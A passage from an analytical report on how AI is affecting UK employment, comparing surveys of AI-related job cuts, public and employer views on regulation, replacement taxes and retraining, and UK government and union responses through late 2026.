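The ONS figure is the highest it found for any size of business. Since 35% of businesses with ten or more employees use AI, at most about 2.5% of them all can have reduced their headcount because of it. The 20% in the King's sample is about eight times that maximum, which matters when "a fifth of employers" is quoted as the national picture.

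Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. ONS asked about overall headcount. A firm that replaced three clerks with AI and hired three engineers would report no change to ONS and a cut to Opinium. A firm that grew by five people instead of ten might do the same. The King's question is therefore better for measuring disruption, and the ONS question for measuring net losses. ONS also let businesses answer "not sure" or "not applicable", and a notable share did, so its figure may miss some cuts.

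Small firms give similar answers in both kinds of survey. In the King's sample, 91% of small firms using AI reported no cuts, close to the Chambers' 95%. The results differ more for medium-sized firms, 24% of which told Opinium they had made cuts, while fewer than 7% told the ONS that AI had reduced headcount. The different wording may not explain the whole gap, and some of it may come from how Opinium recruits respondents.

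The Decision Maker Panel has the strongest sample of executives. Its researchers recruit them by telephone, confirm their position and company, and don't pay them. The executives' reports of sales and employment have tracked the official totals for years. Of the 11% who noticed any effect of AI on staffing, slightly more reported a reduction than an increase, and the average effect was a loss of about 0.14% of jobs in three years.

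The proportion of AI-using firms that have cut headcount may be rising. In January 2026, Egan cited an earlier ONS finding that 4% of firms using AI had done so. By June, ONS put the figure at about 6% among businesses using AI to improve their operations, while 1% had increased headcount. But the June figure covers only some of the firms that use AI, and those are the most likely to report cuts, so the rise may not be real.

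### Whether AI gets the blame for other cuts

All these surveys rely on managers to say why they cut jobs, and managers had reasons other than AI to cut them. Employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, went up in April 2025. The Decision Maker Panel found that more firms had reduced employment because of the increase than because of the higher minimum wage. Employment grew steadily, by about 2.1%, at firms that had not cut staff in response to the tax, but growth "weakened sharply" at firms that had, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025).

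Tax and AI can both contribute to the same job cut. A manager who can no longer afford two receptionists may keep one and install a chatbot to cover the gaps. She could honestly tell one pollster that she cut the job because of tax and another that it was because of AI. Opinium's question used the word "specifically" but offered no other causes, so respondents didn't have to decide which cause had mattered more.

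Managers also have a motive to attribute redundancies to AI. Investors and senior leaders are pressing most of them to use it, and replacing staff with new technology looks better than cutting jobs because of weak sales. But managers also have a reason to avoid mentioning AI, because telling staff that software has replaced their colleagues is bad for morale. None of these surveys checked the stated reasons against a firm's accounts or its use of AI, so the size of any error is unknown.

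In the CIPD's survey, 44% of employers that have deeply integrated AI expect it to reduce headcount in the next year, compared with 25% of all employers using it. The gap is consistent with AI replacing some staff, but the keenest adopters may also be the quickest to attribute job cuts to it.

The second pattern is more suspicious. UK firms in the Decision Maker Panel expect AI to cut employment most in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%) over three years. These industries have many low-paid and part-time workers, whom the tax rise made considerably more expensive to employ, and much of their work involves handling goods or serving people. Firms there may be planning self-service tills and ordering screens. But it would be odd if AI threatened waiters more than office workers, and some managers may be attributing cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

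Reduced hiring is the hardest to attribute. Klein Teeselink thinks some managers may be holding back out of uncertainty. They could truthfully say they had reduced hiring because of AI, even if AI wasn't yet doing any of the work.

### What employers would do next

Opinium asked employers how they would approach the decision if AI meant their organisation needed fewer staff. Of these employers, 30% would see it as "a straightforward business decision" and 20% as a positive step for efficiency. Another 28% would find it uncomfortable but accept it if necessary, and 17% would find it very difficult and try to avoid redundancies.

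King's College London's heading presents the half as a measure of how employers feel about making staff redundant. The question is milder, because a firm that needs fewer people can also wait for some to leave. "Straightforward" might mean that the business case would be clear rather than that the manager wouldn't mind. The 17% is easier to interpret, since this was the only answer that mentioned trying to avoid redundancies. Some of the other employers may hold back out of self-interest, as 48% are concerned about developing senior staff if AI leaves fewer junior roles.

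More recent surveys suggest that further cuts are coming, but their estimates of how many firms will make them differ. The CIPD found in autumn 2026 that 21% of employers expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, while 61% expected no difference. A year earlier the first figure was 17%, and a quarter of those employers expected to lose more than a tenth of their workforce. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reports an October survey by the accountancy firm Deloitte, in which 52% of chief financial officers expected AI to reduce headcount. Deloitte's respondents work for large businesses, and the CIPD found that large businesses were more likely to expect cuts.

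The Decision Maker Panel is more useful here because it asked about the size of the change. UK executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years, up from 0.8% in early 2025. A 1.4% reduction across all 30.2 million payrolled employees would be about 420,000 jobs. Yotzov and colleagues point out that this leaves out jobs at new firms and jobs created because AI makes people richer or goods cheaper. The executives answered before the large improvements in AI agents during 2026, so their forecast of job losses may already be too low.

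Firms expecting staff reductions estimated that about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more staff leaving, though only a small part of the panel answered that question. If they are right, a worker could be right to feel safe in her job while a graduate who can't find one is right to think the same employer is hiring less.

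## What people want done, and who they think will gain

Opinium asked who would mainly receive the economic benefits of AI. Among the public, 65% said wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share the benefits fairly. King's College London published these results for every group.

| Group | Mainly wealthy investors and large companies | Shared fairly across society | Mainly workers whose productivity improves | Don't know | Investors and large companies, leaving out "don't know" |
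|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 65% | 7% | 6% | 22% | 83% |
| Workers | 64% | 8% | 8% | 19% | 80% |
| Young people | 55% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 71% |
| Students | 57% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 64% |
| Employers | 58% | 18% | 17% | 7% | 62% |

Employers are more hopeful than the public, but 58% of them still expect investors and large companies to gain most.

The question left out customers, who often gain from new technology through lower prices, and the government, which could tax the gains and spend the money on public services. Someone could also expect everybody to gain a little and still not think the gains would be "shared fairly". The 65% are therefore saying who they think will gain most, and many of them may expect to gain something themselves.

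When AI takes over a task, the money once spent on wages goes first to the firm and its software supplier. Competition may then force them to cut prices, and staff with enough bargaining power may win higher pay. If neither happens, the owners keep the money. IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a small number of firms and shareholders could capture the gains if workers have no say in how employers use AI.

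Nobody yet knows how the gains from AI will be split between capital and labour. Few employers who have seen gains have so far raised pay or paid more to owners. The AI Economics Institute, a government research body, plans to study the question.

When it comes to finding and keeping a job, 45% of the public think AI will make young people worse off than their parents' generation, and 12% think it will make them better off. Young people are slightly less pessimistic about their own prospects, with 40% expecting to be worse off.

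### Five choices about policy

Opinium showed people pairs of statements and asked which, if either, was closer to their view. In all five pairs below, most of the public chose the statement favouring intervention or sharing the gains.

| In favour | The public | Against | The public | Don't know | Employers, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely to minimise unintended harm, even if development slows | 66% | Let them develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm | 13% | 21% | 66%, 29% |
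| Protect jobs and working conditions, even if AI adoption is slower and growth weaker | 53% | Encourage businesses to adopt AI for growth, even if some jobs go or change | 22% | 25% | 48%, 47% |
| The government should guarantee retraining and support for workers displaced by AI | 53% | Individuals should mainly keep their own skills up to date | 27% | 20% | 51%, 43% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a tax to fund retraining, even if adoption slows | 53% | Let companies adopt AI without paying more tax, even at some workers' expense | 21% | 26% | 49%, 43% |
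| If AI makes workers more productive, they should get higher pay | 58% | Employers should be free to keep the financial gains | 16% | 25% | 58%, 36% |

(A heading in the slides gives 55% for protecting jobs, but the chart shows 53%.)

Employers support these policies almost as much as the public does. The largest gap in support is 5 points, on protecting jobs. But employers are far more likely than the public to oppose the policies, because few employers are undecided. Support for the tax, for example, is only 4 points lower among employers than among the public, but opposition is 22 points higher.

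King's College London wrongly states in the release that majorities of all groups back the tax. Among employers, 49% back it, 6 points more than oppose it. That lead has a margin of error of about 8 points, so employers may be evenly divided.

Some statements required people to accept a bigger trade-off than others. Those on regulation, jobs and the tax all include slower development or adoption of AI, so people who chose them had at least read about a downside. The retraining statement doesn't include who would pay. Support for retraining might have been lower if the statement had included "even if this means higher taxes".

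The regulation question also presents two extremes. It offers no option for light rules on AI companies, and few people would readily accept "unintended harm". The question isn't specifically about jobs either, so people might have been thinking of fraud, faked images or loss of control over AI. Opinium found a related worry about companies that use AI, with 52% of the public and 60% of employers expecting it to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable.

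The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of people in another British survey would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in their previous survey. They did not mention any downside of regulation in the question, so the slightly lower 66% in the King's survey is arguably stronger evidence of support for regulation.

Opinium also asked whether people would prefer AI to bring them higher pay for the same hours or shorter hours with slower pay rises. Among the public, 38% chose higher pay and 25% chose shorter hours, with 37% undecided. Employers preferred higher pay by 62% to 29%.

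### Whether the public wants AI to slow down

Two of the King's researchers interpreted these answers differently in the release. Simperl said the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants developers to do it better. Duffy said the public's instinct is to "move more carefully" and cited the majorities for regulation and for protecting jobs.

Duffy's description fits the answers better. Three of the statements included slower AI as a possible drawback, and a majority accepted it each time. At least 19% of the public must have accepted both slower development for the sake of regulation and slower adoption for the sake of jobs, and the true share is probably much larger.

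Simperl can fairly reply that people may accept a delay without wanting one, as airline passengers accept security queues. Opinium never asked whether AI should develop more slowly for its own sake. There is also evidence that users want better tools, since 65% of workers who use AI have encountered problems with its output, most often factual errors.

But if developers can't make AI both safer and faster, most people have said they would give up speed. Simperl's interpretation also leaves out the 48% who would rather avoid AI altogether, and better products may not win them over. The interpretation fits employers better, because they are evenly split between protecting jobs and pursuing growth, though two-thirds of them also want close regulation.

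Neither interpretation shows how much people would sacrifice. "Weaker" growth could cost each household £50 a year or £5,000, and support would presumably fall as the cost rose.

### Regulation, job protection and pay

Close regulation could require developers to test models before release, report serious incidents and let outside experts check their work. The main economic argument for it is that developers profit from releasing products early, while other people bear much of any harm. But compliance costs burden small firms most, and testing delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Most leading AI companies are also American, so a British law could restrict what they sell in the UK but would have less influence over what they build.

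Protecting jobs could mean making employers consult staff before they introduce AI, or making redundancies slower and more expensive. This would give workers time to find another job. It could also discourage hiring. Klein Teeselink and Carey found that job adverts fell more in countries with strict employment protection. People who already have jobs would gain, but graduates looking for their first could find it harder to get one.

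Higher pay is difficult to require by law because few employers can measure how much of a worker's output is due to AI. Unions would normally negotiate for a share of the gains instead. Negotiation works best where staff are hard to replace, so the workers most threatened by AI may benefit least from it, and it doesn't help people the firm never hired.

### A tax on replacing workers

One argument for a replacement tax is that employers pay National Insurance on wages but not on software. A clerk on £30,000 costs her employer another £3,750 in National Insurance, at the rate of 15% on pay above £5,000 that applied from April 2025. If an AI system that could do all her work cost £32,000 a year, the firm would save £1,750 by replacing her, even though the system would cost more than her wages. A tax of £3,750 a year on the system would remove this tax advantage.

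In *Tax the robots to fix our jobs crisis*, James Reed (2026) urged the next prime minister to tax technology instead of people. Reed heads a recruitment company, which earns money when firms hire. Cutting National Insurance would also correct the tax bias against employing people, without a new tax, but the government would need to replace the revenue.

A tax that is too high prevents changes that would make the country richer. Suppose the AI system cost £25,000. Replacing the clerk would then save £5,000 even without the National Insurance, and she could produce something else if she found another job. A tax of £10,000 would make the firm keep her in work that a machine could do more cheaply. The tax also can't raise money from a replacement it prevents.

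The hardest practical problem is deciding what counts as replacement.

| What the government could tax | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Redundancies that a firm attributes to AI | Firms would give another reason, and would pay nothing for posts they never filled |
| A fall in staff relative to sales | Firms would pay when they outsourced work or raised prices |
| Spending on AI | Firms would pay even when AI helped their staff and replaced nobody |

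Any tax based on reductions in staff would also favour new firms. An established accountancy practice that replaced 20 clerks would pay, while a rival that started with AI and never employed a clerk would not.

These gaps could greatly reduce the revenue. British executives in the Decision Maker Panel expected AI to reduce employment by the equivalent of about 420,000 jobs over three years, or 140,000 a year. A one-off tax of £5,000 per job would raise £700 million a year. But firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If the tax covered only the remaining third, it would raise about £233 million a year, or roughly £1,700 per lost job for retraining.

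Economists usually prefer to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then tax the profits and incomes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examined an exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, a tax on robots is worthwhile while people already committed to routine work are still in the labour force. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose other careers. The argument supports a temporary tax to protect established workers. It applies less well to AI so far, since the clearest evidence of harm is among people starting their careers.

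### Retraining

A retraining guarantee would entitle people who lost their jobs to a course, and probably to some income while they took it. The government could offer it to everyone made redundant, which would avoid arguments over whether AI had caused each job loss but would cost more.

Evaluations of past schemes are mixed. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 studies of employment programmes in many countries. On average, training did little for employment in the first year but more after two or three years. The early effect is small because people on a course spend less time looking for work. A government that judged a scheme after twelve months might therefore close one that would have succeeded.

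American evidence is less encouraging. The research company Mathematica ran a large randomised trial of programmes under the Workforce Investment Act. It found that personal help with finding work raised earnings, but found no evidence that adding funding for training raised them further within 30 months. Many people without the funding found training elsewhere, so the trial could not fully separate the effect of training from that of no training.

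The British government announced a similar scheme, the National Retraining Scheme, in 2017 for workers at risk from automation, and merged it into a broader skills fund in 2020.

Past evaluations also can't show how well retraining works if AI later takes over the new job too. Retraining for work such as care or the building trades is safer, but an office worker of 50 may not want that work or be fit enough for it.

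The survey also asked who should prepare young people for a changed job market, and people could choose up to two answers. Among the public, 35% named schools, 34% the government and 26% universities and colleges. Only 13% named AI companies and 12% employers. Only 20% agree that the education system is preparing young people well for a world shaped by AI.

Among students, 60% think educational institutions can prepare people well for such a job market, and 36% say their own is doing so. The first figure is about institutions in general, and only 26% of students say their own is preparing them badly, while another 31% answered "neither well nor badly". Duffy may therefore be only partly right to treat the difference as a failure to deliver.

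### What the government has done

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions to develop and spread the use of AI |
| June 2025 | Partnership with companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Training target rises to 10 million; new AI and Future of Work Unit |
| June 2026 | AI Economics Institute takes over the unit's work |
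| July 2026 | New prime minister's AI Taskforce |
| September 2026 | Chancellor restores the Union Learning Fund |
| October 2026 | Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms |
| November 2026 | AI Cabinet Committee and plans for an international agreement on AI safety |

Keir Starmer's government mainly wanted Britain to adopt AI faster. According to its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), it aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7 group of rich countries. It consulted on an "AI Growth Lab" for supervised trials of products that current rules hold back, and told regulators to plan how they would enable safe innovation. It also gave £240 million to the AI Security Institute, which has tested 30 advanced models. The government's approach combines safety research with lighter rules for some products, whereas two-thirds of the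 public want close regulation of AI companies.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* says the promised AI bill "has not materialised".

The main skills policy is free training in how to use AI. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reports that the policy aims to train 10 million workers, about a third of the workforce, including at least two million people in small and medium-sized businesses. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) presents the training as a way to prepare workers to benefit from AI.

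The AI training programme is very different from the retraining that 53% of the public want the government to guarantee. According to Workplace Journal's *Government expands AI training programme to upskill 10 million workers* (2026), people who finish receive a virtual badge. Some of the courses take less than 20 minutes. A course that short may show an accounts clerk how to use a chatbot, but it won't give her a new occupation if she loses her job.

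The programme delivered a million courses between June 2025 and January 2026. At that pace it would deliver about nine million by the end of 2030, though to fewer people if some took more than one.

On jobs, the government has mostly funded research. In January 2026 it acknowledged that the evidence was not yet sufficient to answer many of the most important policy questions (UK government assessment), and it set up the AI and Future of Work Unit partly to fill that gap. Mike Clancy, leader of the Prospect union, joined the unit's advisory panel (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*).

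The larger institute that absorbed the unit is a joint body of the Treasury and the technology department, chaired by the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, according to the AI Economics Institute (2026). This could help settle some disputes over how AI is affecting hiring, but the institute does not set policy.

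Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in summer 2026 and within weeks had an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the taskforce as putting AI at the centre of government for the first time.

His government's approach to jobs has changed less. In August an MP asked what the Department for Work and Pensions was doing to reduce the risk of job displacement. The minister, Andrew Western, answered in September by listing the institute, the free courses, technology training for over 400,000 young people, and plans for apprenticeships and work placements, according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). His list did not include a retraining guarantee for displaced workers or a replacement tax.

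Later that month the chancellor, John Healey, announced help for people moving into work, education and training (HM Treasury's *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (2026)). He also restored the Union Learning Fund, which pays for training through unions and which a Conservative government had scrapped six years earlier. The TUC (2026), whose member unions have an interest in the fund, says independent analysis found that it more than pays for itself over time. The fund is the one recent measure that resembles the training people asked for.

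In October, Healey promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind". He planned to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI will reshape jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026) reported that the institute would get an extra £23 million over three years. That is under 4% of the package, and it pays for research into job losses rather than help for people who lose their jobs. Defence against biological threats got £165 million and the AI Security Institute another £120 million. By Budget day the total had passed £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

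Burnham has moved further on safety. On 30 November he called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This is closer to the strict regulation that the public favours. For now, though, he has asked companies to be transparent, and the announcement did not include a law requiring it. None of his four proposed safeguards concerns employment.

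The same day, Liz Kendall wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI had not been a top priority for the government so far. She had been technology secretary in January, so her criticism covers a period when she was in charge of AI policy.

### Unions, businesses and opposition parties

Unions want more influence over how employers use AI. The TUC calls for workers on company boards, wider collective bargaining and a duty on companies to invest in training. It also wants employers to assess how AI affects their workplaces. Its tax proposals include taxing capital gains at the same rates as income and possibly taxing wealth. These would recover some of AI's profits without anyone having to decide which workers AI had replaced.

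Member unions have backed this approach. The TUC's 2026 Congress unanimously passed a motion on giving workers a voice in AI, according to the CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). In Wales, TUC Cymru argues that employers often leave staff out of discussions about introducing AI, according to Shipton's *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (2026).

The main business groups have supported the government's voluntary training. The Confederation of British Industry, the British Chambers of Commerce and the Federation of Small Businesses joined the partnership in January, techUK reports. Joining doesn't commit them to a retraining guarantee or a tax, and the employers in the King's survey are divided on both.

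The opposition parties have differed on how to regulate AI. In government, the Conservatives chose in 2023 to rely on existing regulators instead of a new AI law. In their 2024 manifestos, the Liberal Democrats proposed a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach to AI's risks. These positions all predate the rapid improvement in AI agents during 2026.

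A TUC poll suggests that giving workers more say over AI is popular with voters whom Labour is losing. About Manchester's *TUC calls for step change in UK approach to AI* reports that 50% of the public thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping AI, and 17% were opposed. Support was 60% among Labour voters switching to Reform UK and 71% among those switching to the Greens. The party figures cover only past or present Labour voters, so they don't show what Conservatives or long-standing Reform supporters think, although the article describes agreement across the political spectrum.
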